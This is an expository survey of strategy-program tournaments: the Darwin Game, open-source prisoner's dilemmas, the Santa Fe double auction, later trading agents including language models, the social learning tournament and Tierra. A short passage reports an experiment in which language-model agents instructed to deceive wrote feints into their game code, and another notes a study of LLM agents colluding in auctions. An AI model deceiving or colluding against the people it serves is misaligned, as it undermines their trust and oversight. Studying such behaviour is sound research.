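The LessWrong user lsusr ran another contest in 2020, this time letting programs read their opponents' source code. Under the rules in lsusr (2020), *The Darwin Game*, both players named a whole number from 0 to 5 on each turn. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each player scored its own number, and otherwise neither scored. Because 5 is odd, two players could share the full 5 points equally only by alternating, for example between 2 and 3. Each program began with 100 copies, and its share of all the points scored in a round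 became its share of the population in the next. Copies of the same program automatically got 2.5 points each per turn when they met, so an early lead helped.

An entrant called Vanilla_cabs organized a clique, and eight members submitted versions of a program called CloneBot. Each version began with the same shared code and ended with a section that its member could write privately. The clones would cooperate perfectly with one another and become steadily greedier towards outsiders. From round 90, when the outsiders would presumably be gone, the private sections would take over and the clones would compete against each other. To detect impostors, each clone compared the shared part of its opponent's source code with its own, line by line.

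Another entrant, Multicore, joined the clique to betray it. After more than eight hours of work, Multicore found an obscure character that the comparison treated as a line break but the programming language Python did not. Multicore replaced the real line breaks in much of the shared code with this character, starting inside a comment, which is text that Python ignores. The comparison still found the right lines in the right order, but Python treated them as one long comment and ran Multicore's own code instead.

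Someone in the 2004 MetaFilter discussion had already suggested imitating a Southampton leader. Rogers and colleagues thought this very unlikely to work, because a rival that met each program only once could hardly learn the leader's sequence. Multicore avoided this problem by persuading the clique to share its code.

The resulting program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, cooperated with both the clones and cooperative outsiders. A later post on *The Darwin Game* describes an unofficial run in which the clones and the outsiders wore each other down while the mimic earned points from both. The concluding post reports the official run. A program called MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, but the mimic overtook it in the next 20 and eventually took over the whole population. The clique died out before round 90, so its members' private code never ran. This was a single run, and the clique had won an earlier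 one in which the game engine had bugs.

EarlyBirdMimicBot contained an explicit optimizer. It could simulate an opponent's replies to every sequence of 2s and 3s it might play over its next few moves, and choose the sequence that scored best. Multicore restricted this search to very simple opponents for fear of malicious code. Only two programs in the field qualified, and other people had submitted both at Multicore's request to give EarlyBirdMimicBot easy points. Multicore said afterwards that the simulation had turned out to be unnecessary.

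Simulating an opponent in *The Darwin Game* was risky. According to lsusr's post on the opening rounds, MeasureBot contained code that took effect when an opponent simulated it. The code replaced the opponent's method of choosing moves with one that always played 0, which left MeasureBot free to play 5. This happened to AbstractSpyTreeBot, an entry that simulated its opponents.

The runner-up, by a user called Insub, succeeded without simulation or allies. It opened with 2. Whenever the two players' numbers in the previous round added up to 5, it copied its opponent's last move, so a 2 and a 3 led to steady alternation. Otherwise it chose at random between the larger of the two numbers and 5 minus that number, until the players' choices added up to 5.

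### Cooperating in a single round

Reading source code matters even more in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where there is no history to respond to and no later round to retaliate in. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that can still cooperate safely.

CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two people who both submit it get 3 points each. If one of them submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. Ordinary players can't do this because neither can make their move depend on the other's. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically and has one extra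 space in its code.

DupocBot avoids this by searching all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has already found a proof, and so on forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The theorem applies here because if there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate.

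CliqueBot's designer compared payoffs in advance, by working out what every possible rival could earn against it, but neither program compares them itself. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of programs with only partial information about one another, and found that selection favoured more cooperation when programs could learn more about their opponents.

Such programs have been less impressive in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the methods for analyzing it were so fragile that the top finishers ignored the code. The organizers of a successor contest instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

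### Language models as the designers

Language models can now do the designer's job. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code by showing them 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

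They then had pairs of agents, all running the open-weight model Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. After each game, the agents saw the code and the results and wrote new programs for the next, for ten games in all. The agents played both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

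Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals: to maximize their own payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to write feints into their code, but they did not score substantially more than the agents they played. The cooperative agents put much of their effort into defending against exploitation. The agents told only to maximize their payoff mixed exploitation with defence.

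In a final experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put agents with all three goals into one population and applied evolutionary selection. They report that the agents converged to approximate program equilibria, in which no agent could gain much if it alone rewrote its program. The programs didn't need to plan to reach this point, because the models rewrote them between games and selection determined which agents spread.

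## The Santa Fe trading tournament and later trading programs

Axelrod's tournaments inspired a contest for trading programs. John Rust, John Miller and Richard Palmer ran it at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. The programs competed for profit in a double auction, the kind of market that most large financial exchanges use.

### How a double auction works

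In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and either side can accept the other's best price. Suppose three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one token. Each trader knows only its own limit, which is the most a buyer will pay or the cost a seller must cover.

| Buyer | Will pay up to | Seller | Has a cost of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | D | 30 |
| B | 80 | E | 60 |
| C | 50 | F | 90 |

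B opens with a bid of 40 and E with an ask of 95. A raises the bid to 60, and D lowers the ask to 70. A accepts the 70, so A gains 30 and D gains 40. B and E then trade at 65, and B gains 15 and E gains 5. C and F cannot trade with each other unless one of them takes a loss.

The four gains add up to 90, the largest total possible with these limits. At any price between 60 and 80, exactly two buyers and two sellers want to trade, and economists call such a price a competitive equilibrium. But if C buys from D at 40 and A then buys from E, the only seller left for B is F, whose cost is too high. The gains then total only 60, so the market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains that traders achieve, is 67%.

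The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that small groups of people who knew only their own price limits soon traded close to the equilibrium price. Rust, Miller and Palmer wanted to know whether programs would do the same, and which would earn the most.

### The rules at Santa Fe

The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), a manual for entrants, divides trading into two alternating steps. In the first, buyers can raise the highest bid and sellers can lower the lowest ask. In the second, the highest bidder may accept the lowest ask, and the seller with the lowest ask may accept the highest bid. Once there is both a bid and an ask, nobody else may accept either. Each second step allows at most one trade, after which bidding starts afresh.

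A program could trade up to four tokens in each period, with a separate limit for each token. The limits stayed the same throughout each round, and every program saw all the bids, asks and trades, so it could learn about its rivals as it played. The organizers divided $10,000 in proportion to trading profits, so a program did not need to make more profit than the trader it dealt with, just as Tit for Tat did not need to outscore its opponents.

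Thirty programs took part. Most followed simple rules of thumb based on their authors' intuitions about markets, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), a survey of auction research.

### Kaplan's rule

Todd Kaplan, then a student at the University of Minnesota, submitted the winning program. It makes no offers while other traders raise their bids and lower their asks. It acts when the gap between the best bid and the best ask is small, when the price on offer is good compared with earlier trades, or when time is running out. It then posts the best bid (as a buyer) or the best ask (as a seller) and completes the trade if it is profitable.

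An example in the manual shows how this could work. Bidding restarts after a trade, with a highest bid of 80 and a lowest ask of 250. Two steps later, buyer B3 has bid 180 and seller S2 is asking 200, and B3 accepts. Suppose instead that B3 had held out for a better price, and that another buyer, with a limit of 260, had stayed silent while the other traders brought the bid and ask closer together. That buyer could then have bid 199, replaced B3 as the highest bidder and accepted S2's ask for a profit of 60.

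The manual mentions hanging behind the leaders and jumping in just before a trade, but warns that this "requires good knowledge of the others' probable behavior". Kaplan's program managed without such knowledge, using current and past prices and the time remaining. It did not compare the expected profit from accepting a deal with that from waiting.

*Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) reports that, across a wide range of market conditions, this rule of thumb significantly outperformed more complex programs, including ones that predicted prices statistically, optimized explicitly or learned. The runner-up was very similar, so it is unlikely that the winner was just lucky.

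Rust and colleagues also classified every entry as simple or complex, adaptive or not, predictive or not, random or not, and optimizing or not. Chen and Tai point out in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* that the winner, Kaplan's rule, was simple and had none of the other four properties, but that some programs with the same classification did badly. Kaplan's rule did well because of when it traded. Simplicity alone does not explain its success, any more than it explained Tit for Tat's.

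### When everyone waits

Rust and colleagues then let the more profitable programs become more common. Kaplan's program outperformed the others while the types were roughly equal in number. Once it made up the majority, the market became inefficient, and the programs' shares of the population repeatedly rose and fell, with no lasting winner.

The rules of the auction suggest why. A trader that waits needs other traders to post prices. If nearly everyone waits, there is little to accept until the period is almost over. Trades then crowd into the last few steps, and because each step allows only one trade, some profitable trades never happen. Programs that post prices can then do better than programs that wait, and as they become more common again, the waiting programs have more prices to accept.

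Tit for Tat benefited from its own success in Axelrod's ecological simulation because it cooperated with copies of itself. Kaplan's program depended on traders that earned less than it did, and its success reduced their numbers. *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (2011) calls it a parasite because it relied on other programs to find a stable price. In the 2000 Trading Agent Competition, where programs assembled travel packages for clients by bidding in many auctions at once, most designers also ended up postponing all serious bidding until the end of the game.

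### Random traders

Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report that prices at Santa Fe typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and that the markets were nearly 100% efficient. The 2009 survey gives an efficiency of about 97%, but only for experiments that left out the lowest-ranked programs. Either result might seem to show that the programs traded well.

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested that interpretation with two kinds of traders that had no skill. One kind chose every price at random, and the other did the same but never bid above its limit or asked below its cost. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reproduces the average efficiency of five markets with each kind of trader and with human traders.

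| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, but never at a loss | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

Random traders that avoided losses were about as efficient as people. In the example with six traders, A would bid anywhere from 0 to 100 and C anywhere from 0 to 50, so A would usually bid higher. Likewise, D would usually ask less than F. The auction favours the highest bid and the lowest ask, so it tends to match the traders who have the most to gain, even though none of them is trying to find a good deal.

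High efficiency is therefore mainly evidence about the market's rules. A trader's skill has more effect on who gets the gains than on their total size, and Kaplan's program could earn a large profit without increasing that total.

The rules can do only so much. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the average price in markets of random traders comes close to the equilibrium price only when supply and demand are about equally sensitive to price. Ross Miller's *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* (2002) found a larger failure in markets that required planning. (A different Miller, John, helped run the Santa Fe tournament.) In these markets, demand was higher in the second of two seasons, and buyers could stock up during the first. At the equilibrium price of $1.70, only some buyers should have stocked up.

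The random traders bought too much too early. In typical runs, prices were slightly above $2.00 in the first season and fell to about $1.34 at the start of the second. Efficiency averaged 88% over 2,000 runs. People trading in the same kind of market reached 93% in the first period and 95% to 100% in every later period. Unlike the random traders, they noticed the price changes and adjusted how much they carried over.

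### Optimizers that beat Kaplan's rule

The explicit optimizers of 1990 lost to Kaplan's rule, but later ones did better. In 1997 Cliff published ZIP (Zero-Intelligence Plus), which learns by adjusting its profit margin after each bid, ask or trade, without calculating expected profits. It raises the margin when other traders' deals suggest that it could have earned more, and lowers it when it is losing deals to rivals.

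GD, named after its designers Gjerstad and Dickhaut, does calculate them. It uses recent bids, asks and trades to estimate the chance that another trader will accept each possible price. It then multiplies that chance by the profit it would make. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 has made these estimates:

| Ask | Chance that a buyer accepts | Profit if a buyer accepts | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
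| 70 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 80 | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| 90 | 20% | 30 | 6 |

GD would ask for 80. It optimizes explicitly, as Downing attempted to do in the prisoner's dilemma, but GD can learn about the market from trades it took no part in.

In 2001 researchers at IBM found that modified versions of GD and ZIP made about 20% more profit than people trading in the same market. Two of them, Gerald Tesauro and Rajarshi Das, also tested programs against one another and found that GD and ZIP both outperformed Kaplan's program, whether a single trader of one type competed in a market full of the other or the two types were equal in number.

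Chen and Tai later compared 11 strategies under trading rules like those used at Santa Fe. GD again earned the highest average profit, although its profits varied more than those of simpler programs. Fixed rules of thumb, such as Kaplan's program, generally earned middling profits. The Santa Fe result therefore shows only that the explicit optimizers available in 1990 lost to a good rule of thumb against that set of competitors, not that explicit optimizers are bad at trading.

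Chen and Tai added traders that used genetic programming, a genetic algorithm that works on short programs, and some of these eventually took the lead from GD. Each trader kept its own collection of trading rules, chose one at random each day and periodically replaced the less successful ones. Traders with five or 50 rules took hundreds of days to overtake GD, and in some cases more than a thousand. Those with 20 rules came close but did not overtake it on average.

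The traders with five rules ended up using rules of almost the minimum possible complexity. They optimized by trying rules and keeping the profitable ones, and the simple heuristics they found earned more than a program that estimated probabilities and calculated expected profits.

Another IBM group, led by William Walsh, calculated what would happen if Kaplan's program, ZIP and GD competed in a population where the more profitable strategies spread. The outcome depended on the starting mix of programs. When the researchers transferred a small part of the other two programs' profits to GD, to represent a slight improvement in its design, GD took over the population for most starting mixes.

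### Cliff's 3.4 million markets

For years, researchers regarded a succession of trading programs as the best, first ZIP and GD, then modified versions of GD, and then Adaptive Aggressive (AA), which Perukrishnen Vytelingum presented in his 2006 thesis. AA estimates the equilibrium price and how much prices vary around it, and checks whether its own limit would let it trade profitably at that price. In published tests, it beat ZIP, people and the latest version of GD.

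Cliff (2019), in *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, tested that claim in more than 3.4 million simulated trading sessions. He compared AA with ZIP, with random traders that avoided losses, and with a program called Shaver. Shaver, which makes no estimates and does not learn, improves on the best price on its side of the market by one cent, as long as that would not cause a loss.

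| Test | Sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AA and ZIP, with steady or occasionally jumping prices | 7,800 | AA did better when it was in the majority, and about as well otherwise |
| All four programs, in the same style of market | 546,000 | No meaningful difference in average profit |
| All four programs, with real price movements | 1,716,000 | AA came third, well behind Shaver and ZIP |

The first test was the kind that had made AA's reputation. The second used a wide range of mixtures of the four programs, in markets of 8 to 48 traders. In the third, the equilibrium price followed a day's recorded movements in one of six assets, including IBM shares, copper and crude oil. Orders also arrived at random times, whereas earlier studies had usually given all traders new orders at once.

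Cliff's explanation is that AA's design fitted the experiments that researchers had been copying from Smith since 1962. In those experiments, the equilibrium price stays fixed for long periods, so the average price of recent trades estimates it well. When the equilibrium price keeps moving, that average is out of date. AA had in effect been tuned to those experiments, much as the trained strategies in the prisoner's dilemma were tuned to the Axelrod-Python library.

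Shaver, by contrast, succeeds because it can wait for more intelligent traders to post sensible prices and then offer one cent better, which Cliff calls a free ride. Like Kaplan's program, it relies on other traders to discover the price, but it posts prices constantly instead of staying silent.

The tests have some weaknesses. Cliff had to modify AA to run in his simulator, and the average profits count every mixture of programs equally, whether or not it would ever arise. He also did not test the latest version of GD with moving prices. However, he had little reason to be biased against AA, because although he had designed ZIP, he had also co-written the main journal article on AA. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) reached the same conclusion about AA in further tests.

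The simulator can also affect the ranking. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) found that the order of the leading programs changed when they ran in parallel, so that a trader that calculated slowly could miss an opportunity. *Methods Matter* (2020) also ran traders in parallel and tested GVWY, a program that always quotes its own limit price, which leaves no profit if another trader accepts. GVWY consistently outperformed two of the adaptive traders.

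GVWY can make money because, on such exchanges, a new bid that is higher than an existing ask trades at the ask price. A buyer that bids its full limit of 100 when somebody is asking 80 therefore pays 80 and gains 20. GVWY also needs almost no time to decide. In a market of only GVWY traders, the trader that posted its price first would break even on each trade, and the one that accepted that price would take the whole gain.

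### Language models as traders

Recent experiments have put language models into double auctions. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model. Each could trade one unit per round for five rounds. The equilibrium was six trades per round at $2.00. The table gives the range of averages across the five rounds and how far last-round prices typically were from equilibrium.

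| Traders | Trades per round | Efficiency | Price deviation in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5–7 | not given | 3.5% |

Gode and Sunder's loss-avoiding random traders reached at least 97% efficiency, although in different markets. GPT-5.4 did much worse because its traders rarely accepted a price until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. They usually improved their prices one cent at a time. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes 100 moves, and a round allowed only 300 turns for all 22 traders.

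A similar problem arose when Kaplan's program became too common. A trader that holds out for the best price can do well if others accept worse ones, but when all of them hold out, many never trade. Kaplan's rule at least accepts a reasonable price when time is short. The language models could not easily do the same, because they had information that the number of orders was capped, but not the size of the cap.

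The traders' instructions may also have contributed, since Struski and colleagues told them to maximize profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. The prompt in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), by contrast, instructed sellers to balance high margins against securing trades. Struski and colleagues also warn against treating high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs of collusion, since their own traders produced both in markets that failed to reach equilibrium.

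Language models have done better against simple learning programs. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated repeated double auctions in which households trade electricity. They compared a language model with random bidding and with a bandit algorithm, which usually repeats the price that has worked best so far but sometimes tries another. The language model traded more in the early rounds because it did not have to start by trying prices at random. When conditions changed after training, the bandit did much worse, while the language model kept trading successfully.

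None of these experiments puts language models into the same double auction as Kaplan's program, ZIP or GD, so they do not overturn the earlier rankings. The experiments also keep unprofitable traders, unlike contests in which language-model agents can go bankrupt. Two other contests from 2026 give some idea of how language models compare with specialized programs, although neither uses a double auction.

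*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) had nine kinds of negotiating program compete at once in a market that matched traders on two sides. Some followed fixed rules, some used search or optimization, and others were trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Nine language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, then took part under the same rules. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialized programs by a statistically significant margin and won none. These models were small by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable ones.

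One of the reinforcement learners in that contest found a partner more than 91% of the time in all three conditions, but in two of them it earned less than all eight rivals on the shippers' side of the market. This happened because the information it received in the contest differed from what it had received in training. It gave too much weight to making a deal and too little to the profit from it, the opposite of the mistake GPT-5.4's traders made.

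*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested more capable models in a contest where merchants bid to supply 24 customers whose preferences changed over time. A bandit algorithm that kept separate estimates for each customer earned $1,426, out-earning six of the 11 language models in their basic settings. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976, at a very high reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without extended reasoning and $1,936 with a high level of it. Unlike at Santa Fe, more calculation brought much higher profits. The most profitable merchants were those that earned the most on each sale.

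## The social learning tournament

Kaplan's program and Shaver both profited from prices that other traders had worked out. A tournament on social learning, or learning by watching others, tested how well relying on others' work succeeds when agents can copy one another's behaviour. Rendell and colleagues (2010), who report the results in *Why Copy Others?*, took advice from Axelrod on the design, offered a €10,000 prize and received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

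The organizers wanted to know why copying is so common in nature. Copying saves the effort of trial and error, but the copied information may be wrong or out of date. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which agents who copy at random end up no better off than agents who learn for themselves (Fogarty, Rendell and Laland, 2012, *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament*). Copiers do well while many others are learning for themselves, but lose their advantage as copying becomes common. Most theory therefore predicted that the winner would mix the two kinds of learning.

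### The rules

Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and in every round each payoff had a small chance of changing to a new random value. An agent was born knowing no behaviours and made one move per round.

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| Innovate | The agent learns a random behaviour that it did not know, with its exact payoff |
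| Observe | The agent sees a behaviour that another agent is using and its approximate payoff, but may get the behaviour wrong |
| Exploit | The agent uses a behaviour that it knows and receives the payoff |

Only Exploit produced a payoff, so an agent that spent a round on either kind of learning gave up whatever payoff it could have received in that round. Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round, so they lived about 50 rounds on average. The offspring of a surviving agent replaced each agent that died. A survivor's chance of being the parent was proportional to its average payoff per round of life. Offspring usually ran the same program as their parent, but a few received another program at random.

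In the first stage, each pair of entries met in 20 simulations of 10,000 rounds. One entry started with the whole population and the other tried to invade, with the roles swapped in half of the simulations. An entry's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 rounds. Payoffs had a 1% chance of changing each round. Observe showed one other agent's behaviour, but returned the wrong behaviour 5% of the time. The top ten entries then competed all at once under a wide range of conditions.

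First-stage scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. An entry called discountmachine won both stages. Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, two graduate students at Queen's University in Canada, designed it, according to *Copycat is best strategy of all bar none*, a report from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

### Why copying paid

All ten finalists chose Observe in at least half of their learning rounds, and four of them, including the top two, chose it in at least 95%. In a statistical model of the first-stage scores, always observing was associated with a score 0.43 higher than always innovating, other things being equal. Too much learning of any kind was harmful, and an entry's score was 0.034 lower for every extra tenth of its rounds spent learning.

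Rendell and colleagues attribute the success of copying to the fact that an agent playing Exploit normally uses the best behaviour it knows, so anyone watching sees a behaviour that has already beaten several others. If the average payoff is 10, innovating finds a behaviour worth 10 on average. With payoffs distributed as in the tournament, the better of two random behaviours is worth 15 on average, and the best of five 22.8.

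In the first stage, 53% of Observe moves taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. Copying can still be better than innovating. For an agent that already has a payoff of 15 a round and will ignore anything worse, innovating raises the payoff by an average of 2.2. Watching an agent that uses the best of five behaviours raises it by 9.0 if the behaviour is new, or by 4.2 after allowing for the 53% of attempts that fail.

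Two further experiments support the explanation. Copying did badly in simulations where agents could not benefit from this filtering. When Rendell and colleagues changed discountmachine so that it always innovated instead of observing, it fell from first place to last among the finalists. The changed version could not establish itself against the original until the chance of payoffs changing in each round reached 50%. Errors in copying made almost no difference to the ranking of the finalists, even when an observer learned nothing useful about the payoff.

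The result depends on how productive innovation is. In Rendell and colleagues' tournament, an innovating agent got a single random behaviour. *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (2015) analyses a similar game in which an innovating agent can examine several behaviours and keep the best. In the 2015 game, observing is the best way to learn if innovation covers only a few behaviours at a time and payoffs change slowly.

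### When to learn

Timing mattered about as much as copying. An agent that has never exploited has an average payoff of zero and so cannot reproduce. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game* (Carr, Raboin and colleagues, 2012) points out that a payoff of 10 from a first Exploit in an agent's second round gives the same average, 5 per round, as a payoff of 50 from a first Exploit in its tenth. Entries whose agents sometimes waited a long time before their first Exploit did much worse than the rest.

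Later in life, agents did best to learn just after a good payoff had disappeared. The finalists began learning more within three rounds of a fall in the population's average payoff. Entries ranked near 80th reacted less reliably.

### How discountmachine decided

Discountmachine adjusted each payoff it remembered for the chance that it was out of date. Let *w* be the remembered payoff, *i* the number of rounds since the agent learned it, *p* the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round, and *m* the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. The expected payoff is then

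*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*)

The term (1 − *p*)^*i* is the chance that the payoff has stayed the same throughout. If it has changed, the agent's best guess is the average. Fogarty and colleagues explain that the program estimated *p* by dividing the number of changes it had noticed by the number of rounds it had known the behaviours.

Here is what a remembered payoff of 40 is worth when the average is 10:

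| Rounds since the agent learned it | Payoffs change 1% of the time | Payoffs change 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 37.1 | 20.5 |
| 30 | 32.2 | 11.3 |

Suppose an agent's usual behaviour stops yielding a payoff. The agent remembers another behaviour that yielded 40 ten rounds ago, and it has just seen one that yields 25. It should go back to the remembered behaviour if payoffs change 1% of the time and copy the new one if they change 10% of the time.

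The program also had to decide whether another round of learning was worthwhile. Carr and colleagues, who had entered the tournament themselves, describe how it compared the value of exploiting its best known behaviour with that of possibly learning a better one and using it in all future rounds. It gave later rounds less weight, as an agent should when it may die or the payoff may change.

A simplified version of this calculation uses the numbers from the copying example. The new behaviour is useful only until the agent dies or the payoff changes. It stays useful for an average of 32.6 more rounds if the payoff has a 1% chance of changing each round, and 7.5 rounds if the chance is 10%.

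| Current payoff, lost by observing for one round | Average gain per later round | Total gain, 1% change | Total gain, 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.2 | 138 | 32 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 36 | 8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 14 | 3 |

When payoffs change slowly, an agent earning 15 or 30 should observe, but one earning 40 should not. When payoffs change quickly, only the agent earning 15 should observe. Fast change makes agents lose good payoffs more often, which gives them more reason to learn, but it also gives them less time to use what they learn. This may be why the best finalists learned more as the rate of change rose, but only up to a limit.

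Discountmachine was therefore an explicit optimizer, although its designers had fitted part of its calculation beforehand. They used machine learning to correct the value it gave to observing for how unreliable observation was. The program did not plan sequences of moves, and Carr and colleagues write that none of the entries searched ahead through possible futures the way a chess program does.

### How much the calculation helped

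Fogarty and colleagues sorted all 104 entries into five groups by how they used their memories. Entries in the simplest group ignored their histories, and one of them chose its moves from the digits of pi. Those in the most complex group estimated how the environment was changing and used the estimate to make predictions or to discount old information. This group included discountmachine and the runner-up, intergeneration. It had a significantly higher median score than any other group and supplied ten of the top 20 entries in the first stage.

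That doesn't show that estimating the rate of change itself won matches. In Rendell and colleagues' statistical model, entries that estimated it scored slightly lower than others that copied as much and timed their learning equally well, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Both findings would make sense if the estimate helps a program mainly by improving the timing of its learning. If so, a simpler program that learned at the right moments could do about as well.

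Some simpler programs came close. DynamicAspirationLevel came third in the first stage and sixth in the final. It reduced the remembered value of every behaviour by a set amount each round, regardless of the actual rate of change. Another finalist, copyWhenYoungThenLearnWhenPayoffsDrop, followed the rule described in its name. Carr and colleagues' entry, EVChooser, compared the expected values of its moves much as discountmachine did, but came 15th.

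Intergeneration used the same formula as discountmachine for old information, but discountmachine was the only finalist that estimated future payoffs by giving later rounds less weight. Rendell and colleagues call discountmachine a convincing winner overall, though intergeneration came first when payoffs changed very slowly or when each Observe move showed several agents at once.

A strategy that did more calculation than any of the entries might have done even better. Carr and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches ahead through an agent's possible futures to find a nearly optimal reply to the rest of the population. They repeated the search until it produced a strategy that was close to the best reply to copies of itself. This strategy beat EVChooser in about 70% of 20,000 games. When it had a poor behaviour, it kept looking for a better one, whereas EVChooser usually kept using the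 one it had.

This is limited evidence about the original contest. The search takes so long that Carr and colleagues had to use a game with four possible payoffs and an average life of four rounds. They also gave their algorithm the distribution of payoffs and the rate of change in advance, which entrants did not have. They never tested its programs against discountmachine.

### Copiers need something to copy

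Discountmachine agents could innovate only if they belonged to the first generation of a simulation. Later ones depended on other agents, or on copying errors, for new behaviours. Carr and colleagues illustrate the danger with a population in which every agent has copied a behaviour with a payoff of 9. That payoff then drops to 1. Another behaviour now has a payoff of 8, but no agent finds it because none innovates, and newborn agents go on copying the old one.

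Rendell and colleagues measured this dependence by running each finalist in a population of its own. The programs that ranked highest in the tournament tended to earn the least when alone. In such a population, a program that relied entirely on copying could not maintain high payoffs without copying errors to introduce new behaviours. But discountmachine won the final even when the organizers removed those errors, because other finalists were innovating. Pure copiers could invade a population of programs that did some innovating because they maximized their own expected payoff, even though the population then earned less on average.

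Agents in this tournament competed to reproduce, but any number of them could use the best behaviour without reducing its payoff. One agent's success in a round therefore did not hurt the others in that round the way it can in trading or the prisoner's dilemma. Agents could not hide what they were doing or choose whom to watch. Copying would be less useful if a behaviour's payoff fell as more agents used it, or if agents had a reason to mislead observers.

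### The follow-up tournament

A second tournament, with €25,000 in prizes, drew 51 entries. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The organizers added three extensions, which let agents improve a behaviour they already knew, choose whom to copy, or migrate between populations. Entries first competed in pairs, with one extension at a time. The top ten in each extension then competed together, and the top five from each of these groups went on to a final with all three extensions. Cownden and Lillicrap won again, with a program called farsightpolymorph.

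Most of the published analysis concerns the first extension, which added a move called Refine. Each use raised the payoff of one behaviour, by less each time, and about ten uses took it above the best unimproved behaviour. An agent gave up a round's payoff to refine a behaviour, but others could then copy the improved version with a single Observe move. In the first stage, entries that refined more tended to score slightly lower, although all agents earned more in populations where refinement had accumulated.

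The top four entries did refine, but only under restricted conditions. One successful entry, modes, refined only when an agent was old. Miu and colleagues then tested refining programs drawn from the top ten against a simple rule, under which an agent observes once and exploits what it saw for the rest of its life. The refiners did better while behaviours were mostly unimproved. Once refinement was high, the simple rule could invade, because almost any behaviour an agent might observe was already good and further learning only wasted time.

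Farsightpolymorph avoided much of this disadvantage because it stopped refining when it estimated that the level was already high. After that, it played almost exactly like the simple rule.

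## Self-replicating programs and Core War

In the contests described so far, programs earned points or profits, and the organizers' software copied any that multiplied. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the biologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulated computer in which every program has to copy itself and the only measure of success is how many copies survive.

### How Tierra works

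Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. The ancestor searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, starts the copy running, and repeats the process. The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time.

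The programs take turns running. Once they fill 80% of the memory, at about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper starts removing them. It generally removes the oldest first, but a program that makes errors moves up the queue.

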